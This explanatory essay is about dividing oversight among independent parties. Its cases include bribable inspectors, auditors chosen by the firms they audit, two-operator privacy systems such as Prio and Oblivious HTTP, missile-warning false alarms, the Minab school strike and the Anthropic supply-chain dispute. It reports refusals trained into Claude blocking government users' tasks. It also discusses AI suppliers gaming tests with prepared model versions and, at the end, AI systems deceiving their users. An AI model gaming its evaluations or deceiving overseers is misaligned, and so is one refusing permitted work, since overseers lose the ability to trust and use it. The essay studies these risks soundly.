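If one inspector checks both air and water, he knows exactly how much his silence is worth. When he finds violations in both, he can demand a bribe of 100, so the regulator must offer him 100 to report them.

Now suppose one inspector checks water and another checks air, and neither sees the other's findings. The water inspector finds a violation and considers asking for a bribe. If the air inspector has found nothing, the water inspector's silence saves the factory only the fine of 20. If the air inspector is about to report a violation, the same silence saves it 80, the difference between a shutdown and a single fine. The water inspector doesn't know which is true, so he can ask for no more than 20 if he wants to be sure the factory will accept. The regulator can therefore keep him honest with a reward of 20, and the same goes for the air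 inspector.

| Violations found | Chance | Reward needed with one inspector | Total reward needed with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 1/4 | 100 | 40 |
| Average cost | | 35 | 20 |

Each inspector can get less out of a corrupt deal, though the inspectors are no more honest than before. The table leaves out the second inspector's wages, which the saving of 15 has to cover.

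The result depends heavily on how the inspectors bargain. Laffont and Martimort derived it for offers that the agent would accept whatever its characteristics, which in the example means bribes of 20 or less. An inspector might instead demand 80. Half the time the factory would pay, and the other half it would refuse and he would report the violation and collect his 20. He would average 50, well above the reward for honesty. A refused demand would have to cost him at least 60 to deter him, perhaps through a fine from the regulator after the factory complains.

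The factory may also make the first offer. It knows what both inspectors have found, so when the air inspector is about to report, it can offer the water inspector 25 and still gain. To outbid such offers, the regulator would have to pay each inspector at least 80 whenever both find a violation. The average cost would then be 50, which is more than a single inspector would cost.

Each inspector's findings must also be hard to predict from the other's. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a factory caught polluting the water is also caught polluting the air. The water inspector can then be fairly confident that his silence is worth 80, and a refused demand would have to cost him 540 to deter him from asking for that much. Separate employers and offices would provide little of the intended protection if each inspector could predict what the other had found.

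The most obvious objection is that the inspectors may collude. If both find violations and share what they know, they can together demand 100, as the single inspector could, while honest reports would earn them only 40. The regulator must either prevent them from sharing information or raise the total reward to 100 again, and it now has two inspectors to employ. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, describes a related difficulty. When several agents have related private information, a principal can in theory learn the truth by comparing their reports, but collusion among the agents hinders this.

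Separation may also be hardest to set up where it would help most. In *Separation of powers and development*, Laffont and Meleu (2001) concluded from a model of corruption that dividing powers is more valuable in developing countries and, for the same reasons, more expensive to put in place.

The backchecks in Gujarat overlapped with the auditors' work, so they could show that an auditor's reading was false. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the inspectors look at different things, so they cannot contradict each other. A regulator could combine the two methods, but either would fail if the second party colluded with the first.

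### Who hires the firm that checks an AI supplier

Suppose the operator of the dam wants an outside firm to test firm B's forecasting model. The easiest option for the operator is to tell B to get a certificate. B will then choose the tester, negotiate the fee and switch testers next year if it dislikes the result. The tester, like Gujarat's auditors, will lose a customer if it reports a bad result, even if it has separate owners and an unrelated model of its own.

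The operator could instead choose the tester, or have a regulator assign one, and pay a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work. If B has to pay, it can contribute to a common fund with other suppliers. The Gujarat experiment shows little about whether suppliers would accept this, because the researchers raised the fund's money themselves.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms in the world can test a flood-forecasting model, each will deal with B again and may hope to get other work from it. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend time learning a client's books, and the same would apply to testing a complicated AI system. But Idowu and colleagues note that overseers who deal with an industry for years may adopt its outlook, which is why some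 agencies rotate their staff. Rotation alone is a weak remedy. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years with the same factory, but the factory chose the next firm.

An auditor can also depend on the audited company for access. Under both sets of rules in Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day. An AI supplier that controls the tester's account could go further by providing a specially prepared version of the model, limiting the number of tests or closing the account after a bad result. The operator would do better to require access to the system that actually runs at the dam, through an account that B cannot close. If the tester rents its own base model from B, it has another reason to soften its findings, since B could raise the price or withdraw the model.

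Using an AI model as the tester doesn't remove these pressures, because the company that runs the model still wants the fee and decides how serious a fault must be before the model raises an alarm. If clients dislike alarms, the company can raise the threshold a little each year without taking a bribe or making a false statement.

Penalties work only if the offender remains identifiable. Gujarat's regulator could strike off a named firm, but Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter an AI agent at almost no cost, so a ban on one model may leave a nearly identical successor with a clean record. Barring the company that supplied the model is harder to evade, although companies can change their names too.

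Finally, the operator needs its own backchecks, done by people who have no prospect of working for the firms they check. It should inspect firm A's gauges on days that A cannot predict, and save its own copy of each of firm B's forecasts as soon as B issues it, so that B cannot alter the forecast after the river rises.

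## Privacy systems run by two separate operators

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second measurement could contradict a false reading. If two companies secretly pool their users' data, there may be no false reading to catch. Engineers have nonetheless built several privacy systems that are safe only if two operators never do this, and they state this condition in the standards. Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood call non-collusion "a fundamental requirement" of such designs in *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, which the Internet Architecture Board issued as RFC 9614.

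### Adding up numbers that neither server can read

Suppose a browser maker wants to know how often its browser crashes, but users would rather keep their own counts private. One user's browser crashed 7 times last month. The browser picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 58, and sends it to one server. It sends 50 to a second server, because 58 + 50 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing, and 58 and 50 are the shares.

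The first server learns nothing from 58, because the browser chose it without regard to the 7. The second server learns nothing from 50 either. If the secret were 0, the other share would be 51, and if it were 100, the other share would be 50. Each possible secret matches exactly one value of the other share, and all those values were equally likely, so even a faster computer could not work out the secret from 50 alone. But if the servers combine their shares, they can recover the 7 with one addition.

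They can also compute a total without comparing individual shares. Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the result.

| | Crashes | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 7 | 58 | 50 |
| Second user | 5 | 90 | 16 |
| Third user | 12 | 31 | 82 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 24 | 78 | 47 |

The published totals, 78 and 47, add up to 125, which is 24 modulo 101. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 101 the servers would have reported 120 crashes as 19.

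*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) turned this scheme into a practical system. Its main addition deals with users who cheat. Suppose each browser should send shares of 1 if it crashed at all and shares of 0 if it didn't. A user who sends shares of 60 adds 60 to the count, and neither server can tell, because every share looks random.

Prio therefore makes each browser send a proof that its number is allowed. A number x is 0 or 1 exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. The servers can add and subtract their shares separately, but multiplication is harder, so the browser does the multiplications and proves that the results are correct. It builds a polynomial f that passes through the first factor of every multiplication in the check, and a polynomial g that passes through the second factors. Each also passes through one random value, which helps hide the data. The browser then computes h = f·g and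 sends each server a share of h.

The servers use h to see whether the check comes out at zero, and they test whether h equals f·g at a random point that the browser could not predict. If the check has M multiplications, a false h can agree with f·g at no more than 2M points. With one multiplication and a modulus of 101, that is at most two of the 101 points. With a 20-digit modulus, a false h has almost no chance of passing.

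The proof shows only that a number is allowed, so the number may still be false. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that cannot report a speed of 100,000 km/h if the maximum allowed value is 200 km/h, but can still misreport its speed within that range. In their test with five servers, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy protection.

Prio keeps individual answers private if at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all of them are. Suppose again that each operator has an independent 0.05 chance of becoming dishonest. With two servers, there is a 0.0025 chance that both do, which would expose users' answers, and a 0.0975 chance that at least one does, which would allow a false total. With five servers, the chance that all become dishonest falls to about 0.0000003, but the chance that at least one does rises to 0.23. Corrigan-Gibbs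 and Boneh decided against protecting the total from malicious servers because doing so would reduce privacy and speed.

### Divvi Up and the search for a second operator

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) is the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, a free service for website security certificates. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it was one of the data processors in a Prio-based system for Apple and Google's exposure notifications, according to Divvi Up, the service that grew out of that work. Divvi Up now uses a newer protocol based on Prio. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies this protocol and was still being drafted as an internet standard in October 2026.

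Firefox is its best-known user. According to *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023), Firefox sends one share of each measurement to ISRG's server and the other to a server run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Both servers return their partial sums to Mozilla, which adds them.

Divvi Up had processed more than 4.5 billion reports by the summer of 2026, at times over 450 million in a week. Jones and Geoghegan (2026) recall in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that the hardest obstacle to such systems was finding an independent organization willing to run the second server, a role ISRG offers to fill. Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* that cloud costs for one server handling 100 million reports a week are about $2,000 a month, or less than $5 per million reports.

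A dishonest operator can sometimes expose a user's data without the other operator's help. In one version of the protocol, a server called the leader decides which reports to add together. The servers publish a total only if the batch is large enough. If the minimum is 100 reports, the leader could combine one real user's report with 99 fake reports of zero, and the total would be that user's answer. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest checking that reports come from enough different users, or having each server add random noise to its sum. The noise protects users even if the other server is malicious, but it makes the totals less accurate.

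### Relays that separate who from what

Secret sharing works well for statistics, but a user who wants a web page or a search suggestion needs an answer to a particular request. In Oblivious HTTP, the browser encrypts the request so that only a server called the gateway can read it, then sends it to a relay run by a different organization. The relay can see the user's IP address, which identifies the internet connection, but cannot read the request. It forwards the request to the gateway over a connection that many users share. The gateway decrypts the request but cannot see who sent it. The answer returns by the same route.

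Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) named Fastly, a company that speeds up the delivery of web content, as the operator of Firefox's relay. Firefox can send some technical data through the relay, and Mozilla's *Firefox Privacy Notice* describes the same method for the search suggestions that Mozilla shows US users as they type.

Apple's Private Relay, which covers browsing in Safari, uses two relays. Apple runs the first, which can see the user's IP address but not the name of the website, according to Apple's *About iCloud Private Relay*. An outside company runs the second, which decrypts the name of the website and connects to it from a temporary IP address. The only information the second relay has about the user is their approximate region. Apple declined to name its partners at the launch in 2021, but Gruber (2021) quoted an industry analyst who had identified them as Akamai, Fastly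 and Cloudflare. Fastly and Cloudflare have since described their roles publicly.

| Service | One operator | The other operator |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox statistics through Divvi Up | ISRG receives one share | Mozilla receives the other share and the totals |
| Firefox requests through Oblivious HTTP | Fastly sees the IP address | Mozilla sees the request |
| Safari browsing through Private Relay | Apple sees the IP address | Akamai, Cloudflare or Fastly sees the website's name |

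In all three services, the company that makes the browser runs one of the two halves. A user who worries about Mozilla or Apple therefore relies on one outside organization to refuse to cooperate with that company.

Relays also give a weaker guarantee than secret sharing, because one party reads the whole request. Kühlewind and colleagues point out that a telemetry report may include the user's email address, in which case hiding the IP address achieves little. The first relay in a chain may be able to guess what a user is doing from the timing and size of the encrypted traffic. Padding the traffic or adding fake requests would make this harder, but operators seldom do either because of the expense.

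### What backs the promise not to collude

The relay and the gateway in Oblivious HTTP can match every request to an IP address if they compare their traffic. Kühlewind and colleagues accept that no technical measure in a protocol can currently guarantee that two organizations are not colluding. They suggest contracts that forbid keeping or sharing logs, audits to check compliance, and adding operators so that more of them would have to collude.

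Vittorio Bertola, of the software company Open-Xchange, objected to an early draft. Bertola (2022) argued that a contract makes two companies more dependent on each other, that outsiders cannot see or verify the contract, and that companies that make money from user data will always have a reason to share it. He also thought it strange to protect privacy by sending data through more companies. He wanted users to be able to choose from many independent relays. Kühlewind replied that the user may have a contract with the relay's operator, who then has an incentive to keep the user's trust. Bertola answered that in existing services the maker of the device or browser chose the route.

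Bertola's point about incentives applies much less to ISRG, a nonprofit with no advertising business, than to a company that profits from profiling people. His point about who chooses the operators is harder to answer, because Mozilla picked ISRG and Fastly, much as factories in Gujarat picked their auditors.

Mozilla relies heavily on reputation. It argues that Fastly and ISRG have staked their reputations on running the services faithfully, so they would have a strong incentive to refuse even if Mozilla asked them to cheat. ISRG would certainly have a lot to lose, since Let's Encrypt also depends on public trust. But the deterrent also depends on how likely exposure is. In the notation of the Gujarat example, it equals dF, the chance of exposure times the resulting loss. A $100 million loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure deters no more than a $100,000 fine that is sure to be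 imposed.

Collusion between the two operators may be very unlikely to be exposed. If Mozilla and ISRG copied each other's shares, the published totals would be the same and no user would notice. An auditor might find a permanent data link between two companies, or logs that they had promised to delete, but would probably miss a single copy on a portable drive. An employee might reveal the collusion. A researcher could send unusual requests through a relay and watch for advertisements that match them, though this would catch only colluders who used the data in a visible way. The absence of any known breach is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

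Prompt deletion offers better protection because it needs only one honest operator. If ISRG deletes a user's share, 58, after adding it to the sum, Mozilla's share, 50, is useless from then on, even if both organizations later come under dishonest management. A relay that keeps no logs protects past requests in a similar way. Auditors can also check a deletion process more easily than they can prove that two companies never communicated.

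### One host, one program, one court

Two operators can expose users without any agreement between them. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both store unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company can reconstruct the measurements. Geoghegan and Jones based their cost estimate on a server at Amazon Web Services, so a customer who ran the other half of the system there would need to keep Amazon from reading the shares. Kühlewind and colleagues describe a related danger, in which each operator passes its information to others and someone combines it. Two relays that sold their logs to the same data broker would leave their users as exposed as if the relays had colluded.

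The two operators may also depend on the same software. ISRG publishes the code of its server program, Janus, so outsiders can inspect it, and a customer can use it to run the other half of the system. If both operators use Janus, a flaw that leaks shares may affect both at once. Jones and Geoghegan hope other organizations will write compatible programs, which would reduce this risk.

The browser may matter even more, since it handles the 7 before splitting it. If an update made Firefox send Mozilla the original number as well as the shares, ISRG's work would not protect users' privacy, even if ISRG made no mistakes. Anyone can read Firefox's source code, which makes such a change risky for Mozilla, but ISRG could not detect it from the shares it receives.

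Separate companies may also answer to the same courts. All the operators in the table have their headquarters in the United States, so one government could demand records from both halves of each service. Using operators in two countries would make this harder, though governments can cooperate. Deleting shares also helps, because an operator cannot hand over shares it no longer has, but it would not protect against an order to start saving them, if the law allowed one.

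The choice of relays may narrow as the services grow. The more people use the same relay, the harder it is for a gateway's operator to guess who sent a request, so Kühlewind and colleagues expect some pressure towards a few large relays. Fastly already works for both Mozilla and Apple. It sees addresses in one service and website names in the other. These come from different traffic, but the overlap suggests that few companies can do this work at scale.

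### Why an AI pipeline gets a weaker guarantee

In Prio, a server learns nothing from its own shares, however it analyzes them. The dam operator cannot easily use shares to hide data from firm B's forecasting model. If the river stands at 7 metres and B receives only the share 58, B cannot make a forecast. Cryptographers have methods for computing any function on shares, but Jones and Geoghegan describe them as far too resource-intensive for the volume of data that a real application produces. Divvi Up is fast because it computes little more than sums, counts and histograms.

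Secrecy would also solve only part of the problem at the dam. A shared penalty for false alarms could still lead B and C to open the gates late, even if neither had learned anything it shouldn't or broken a non-collusion agreement.

The relay idea transfers better. B needs water levels and rainfall, but it may not need to know which dam they come from. If an intermediary removed the dam's name and mixed its requests with those from other dams, B would find it harder to single out this dam or to arrange anything with C about it. B might still recognise the river's distinctive pattern of rises and falls from public records.

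Secret sharing could also enforce the rule that the gates open only if all three firms approve. The operator could split the opening code into three shares and give one to each firm. This would not help if a broken gauge misled all three firms, because they would combine their shares in good faith.

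## Sensing, analysis and decision in military systems

One faulty instrument can mislead several honest organizations, so they need a second instrument that the same fault will not affect. The United States built its missile warning system on this principle. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, ground radars track the missile itself, and people compare the two before deciding what to do. The American targeting system in the 2026 war on Iran also drew on several agencies and companies, but they worked largely in sequence. According to press reports, an outdated record of one building passed from step to step until missiles hit a school.

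### Two ways to see a missile

Using two physical principles is known as dual phenomenology. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called it a fundamental design feature. Some natural events resemble a rocket engine in infrared satellite data, but radar finds no missile to track.

The warnings went to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which judged whether an attack was under way; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; and the Pentagon's main and alternate posts. The satellites and the newest radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. NORAD analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so their duty officers had two separate displays of any submarine attack. Most other sensors, including the radars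 that watched for land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD.

When a sensor picked up something unusual, officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
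|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The sensors had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so false indications were common. A second kind of sensor makes them much less dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the satellites give 70 false indications a year and the radars 10, at unrelated times, and that each lasts ten minutes. A false satellite indication overlaps a false radar indication if they start within ten minutes of each other. With 525,600 minutes in a year, this will happen about 70 × 10 × 20 ÷ 525,600 = 0.027 times a year, or once in 38 years.

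But confirmation takes time. A land-based missile would arrive about 30 minutes after launch, and the radars would detect it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner. SAC therefore let its bomber crews start their engines on an unconfirmed warning, since they could switch them off again.

### Simulated missiles in November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet attack. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to simulated data that had accidentally entered the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an introduction to a set of declassified records, gives routine testing of an overworked computer system as the apparent cause. The satellites and radars had detected no launches, and the alarm lasted about six minutes.

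The sensors could contradict the alarm because the false data entered the system downstream of them. If the test had instead fed matching signals into both the satellite and the radar data, both would have shown an attack that wasn't happening, even though the two sensors work on different physical principles.

NORAD later opened a separate test centre, with no electrical connection to the live system, where engineers could try out new software and equipment. This addressed the 1979 failure more directly than another sensor would have.

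### A faulty chip in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no sign of a launch. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft to start the engines, then had them shut the engines down when the display cleared. Soon the display showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command post received a warning of submarine-launched ones.

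Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts concluded within minutes that the warnings were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving significantly different warnings.

NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while trying to find its source, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the fault to a chip in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously so that the posts could tell the line was working. When there were no missiles to report, the missile counts in the messages were zeros, and the chip changed some of these zeros to 2s at random.

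SAC received the same sensor data by two independent routes, directly and after processing by NORAD. This independence was useful that night because the fault affected only the NORAD route, and SAC could compare the two. The heat sensors and radar did not need to check each other, because neither had detected anything. If all the data had passed through NORAD, SAC would have had to rely on the odd pattern of the numbers and a telephone call.

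The odd pattern was partly luck. The simulated attack of 1979 was presumably meant to look realistic, so officers could not have relied on an odd pattern to recognize it. Checking the sensors would have shown that either alarm was false, because they had detected no attack.

NORAD's staff could not see the false warnings because they had no display of what their system was sending to the other posts. Engineers added such a display after June and changed the quiet message so that it no longer had the format of an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the crews.

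Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step. They were less sure that the same people could have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of false data. There was "an air of confusion" even after officers knew the warnings were wrong. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off because the conference procedure called for it, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

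The senators thought the warning system was harder to run because four Air Force commands shared its management, although they found no evidence that this had contributed to the alarms. They recommended putting the equipment and budgets under one commander. But they wanted to keep different people responsible for judging whether an attack was under way and for deciding how to respond, since each job would be hard enough under the pressure of a possible attack. They acknowledged that hardly anyone had formally studied whether to separate these two jobs.

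The warning computers remained a weak point. In 1981, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed this on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. GAO testified in 1985 that false events were still occurring, and that the computers at NORAD and the other commands did not process data identically. Such differences can help expose an error at one command, but they can also make two commands disagree when the sensors are working properly.

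### Who supplied what in the war on Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon used the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System both to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them, according to US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

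On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 120 children, and estimates of total deaths range from 150 to 175. The table lists who reportedly did what.

| Step | Who did it | What reportedly happened before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery and intelligence | US intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency | The target record still described the school as a military building |
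| Targeting platform | Palantir | Maven helped staff to select and plan strikes |
| Language model | Anthropic, whose Claude was reportedly part of Maven | Claude suggested targets, but its role in this strike is disputed |
| Review for civilian harm | A team at Central Command, the headquarters running the war | The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one |
| Decision | Officers at Central Command | They attacked the building as a military target |

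The building once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that satellite images showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

A US government intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the systems involved did not exchange data. This comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency coding that reached Central Command still labelled the building as military.

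Officials may have had another chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites ProPublica for the cut to Central Command's civilian-harm team.

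### The dispute over the cause

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Semafor noted that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with earlier ones. Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors, though the newsletter's headline mentions only AI.

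Palantir denies that there is evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). heise online reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in selecting the target (*Alleged US attack on school in Iran*).

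These accounts conflict less than they seem to from the headlines. A person may have approved the strike based on an old record, after a fast system had made it easy to skip slower checks. But the press accounts may not be independent, since several rely on anonymous officials who know the same unreleased review. Their agreement that the intelligence was outdated is therefore weaker evidence than if each newspaper had obtained the target record itself.

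The Pentagon has published no findings that could settle the matter. An official told Associated Press (2026) that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the strike had hit the school. Members of Congress demanded the results of its investigation in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold the results until after the November elections. Officials had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

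### How the error could travel

If the press accounts are right, the old label had the same effect as the stuck gauge at the dam, and every later step could work as designed without correcting it. A platform can accurately display a record that is wrong. A language model given a file that labels a building a "military facility" could reasonably rank it as a target, as could an officer reading the same file. A second model from another company would probably have agreed if given that file.

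The strike is evidence about how organizations inherit each other's errors and divide responsibility. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agencies, Palantir and Anthropic colluded, or that their systems had learned to coordinate. The analyst had reported the change, the platform had reportedly shown warnings, the companies had supplied tools that other people operated, and the officers had a record that listed the building as military. The people and companies involved can each point to a failure elsewhere in the chain. Contracts can make this worse if each supplier promises to do its own step properly and none has to check the final target against what is actually there.

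In 1980, SAC's officers could see the sensors' own data alongside NORAD's version of it. Similarly, a targeting officer could be shown a recent photograph of the building beside its label, both dated. This would require staff but not a second AI system. If comparing the old and new images took half an hour per target, a list of 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. That would be difficult on the first day of a war, when Claude reportedly suggested roughly that many targets, but manageable in the months before it. The school had already been separate from the base for about ten years.

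The two systems also differed in what happened when information was in doubt. SAC responded to an unconfirmed warning by starting engines, a step it could reverse. A missile strike cannot be reversed, so a strike based on old intelligence should wait until someone has checked the target. According to CNN, users could dismiss the platform's warnings. A rule blocking the strike until a named person recorded a new check would have been harder to ignore, though it would also have delayed attacks on many genuine targets.

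### What a buyer has to trace

An operator that divides work among separate firms also needs to know what those firms buy. Suppose the dam's operator asks B and C for a list of their main suppliers:

| | Firm B (forecast) | Firm C (recommendation) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model X, through a reseller | Model X, from its developer |
| Cloud | First provider | Second provider |
| Data | Firm A's gauges and the national rainfall service | Firm B's forecast and the national rainfall service |
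| Subcontractor | A company that maps the riverbed | The same mapping company |

The firms have different owners and cloud providers, but three of the four rows show a shared dependency. The operator could easily miss the first, because only the reseller would appear on B's invoice.

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows how indirectly a military can obtain a model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the military used special versions, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also sold products that contained Claude, or that they had made with its help "to various degrees". A buyer that searched only its direct contracts for Anthropic's name would have missed much of this use.

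Versions of a model that share a name can behave differently. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A buyer that had tested Claude Gov would have learned little about how the CDC's version would behave.

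A buyer should also ask who can change a model after it has been tested. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, deployed Claude Gov models were static, and Anthropic could not alter them, shut them down or see the military's prompts. To replace a model, Anthropic had to train and supply a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before approving. An operator that uses a model over the internet may have much less control, so its contract should require notice before the supplier changes the version.

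Data should come with its date and source. A supplier can truthfully say that a target list came from the Defense Intelligence Agency without revealing that nobody had checked an entry against a recent image. For the dam, B should have to disclose which subcontractor surveyed the riverbed and when it last did so.

Suppliers can fail together by becoming unavailable as well as by making the same mistake. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government service USAi suspended all of the company's models immediately, and the following Monday the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems. If B and C both depended on Claude, one such order would leave the operator without a forecast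 or a recommendation.

### A supplier's limits as a safeguard or a threat

The order followed a dispute over which uses a supplier may refuse. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The war secretary, Pete Hegseth, answered that other vendors had never raised these concerns and that no vendor would have a veto over the department.

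Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology.

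On 27 August, the California court ruled against the designation under the first law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, but it had no basis for treating Anthropic as a saboteur.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it believed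 the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on the company's opinions.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, but the September ruling stands unless the court changes it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

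The arguments partly concern different kinds of limit. The two restrictions that Anthropic kept were contract terms, and the California court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. But refusals that Anthropic trains into a model can stop a task without anyone at the company knowing. The Pentagon can test for these refusals before it deploys a model, but no test covers every request users might make in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

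A third kind would have involved Anthropic much more closely, as an approver in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that the company's leaders had wanted officials to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

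Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty the Pentagon should not have to accept. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented from the September ruling, said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

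Both sides are describing a supplier's veto. Like one firm's veto over opening the dam's gates, it can stop a wrongful act or block a necessary one, and its value depends on how often it does each, which neither court had to measure. Anthropic's restrictions would probably not have protected the school in Minab, because a ban on autonomous warfare does not apply to a strike that a person approves, and neither restriction required anyone to look at a new photograph.

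If the dam's operator wants C's refusal to count as a safeguard, it should settle the terms before the river rises. The contract can state what C's model may refuse and how quickly it must report a refusal. It should also name someone other than the engineer who made the request to decide whether to overrule a refusal. If that engineer can switch to a more compliant model, C's refusal will only cause a delay.

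## Proposals to divide AI work among diverse systems

In the cases so far, the parties who might have colluded were people or companies. An AI system could also deceive its users for reasons of its own, and if it is more capable than they are, they may need other AI systems to check it. Eric Drexler proposed a way to do this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

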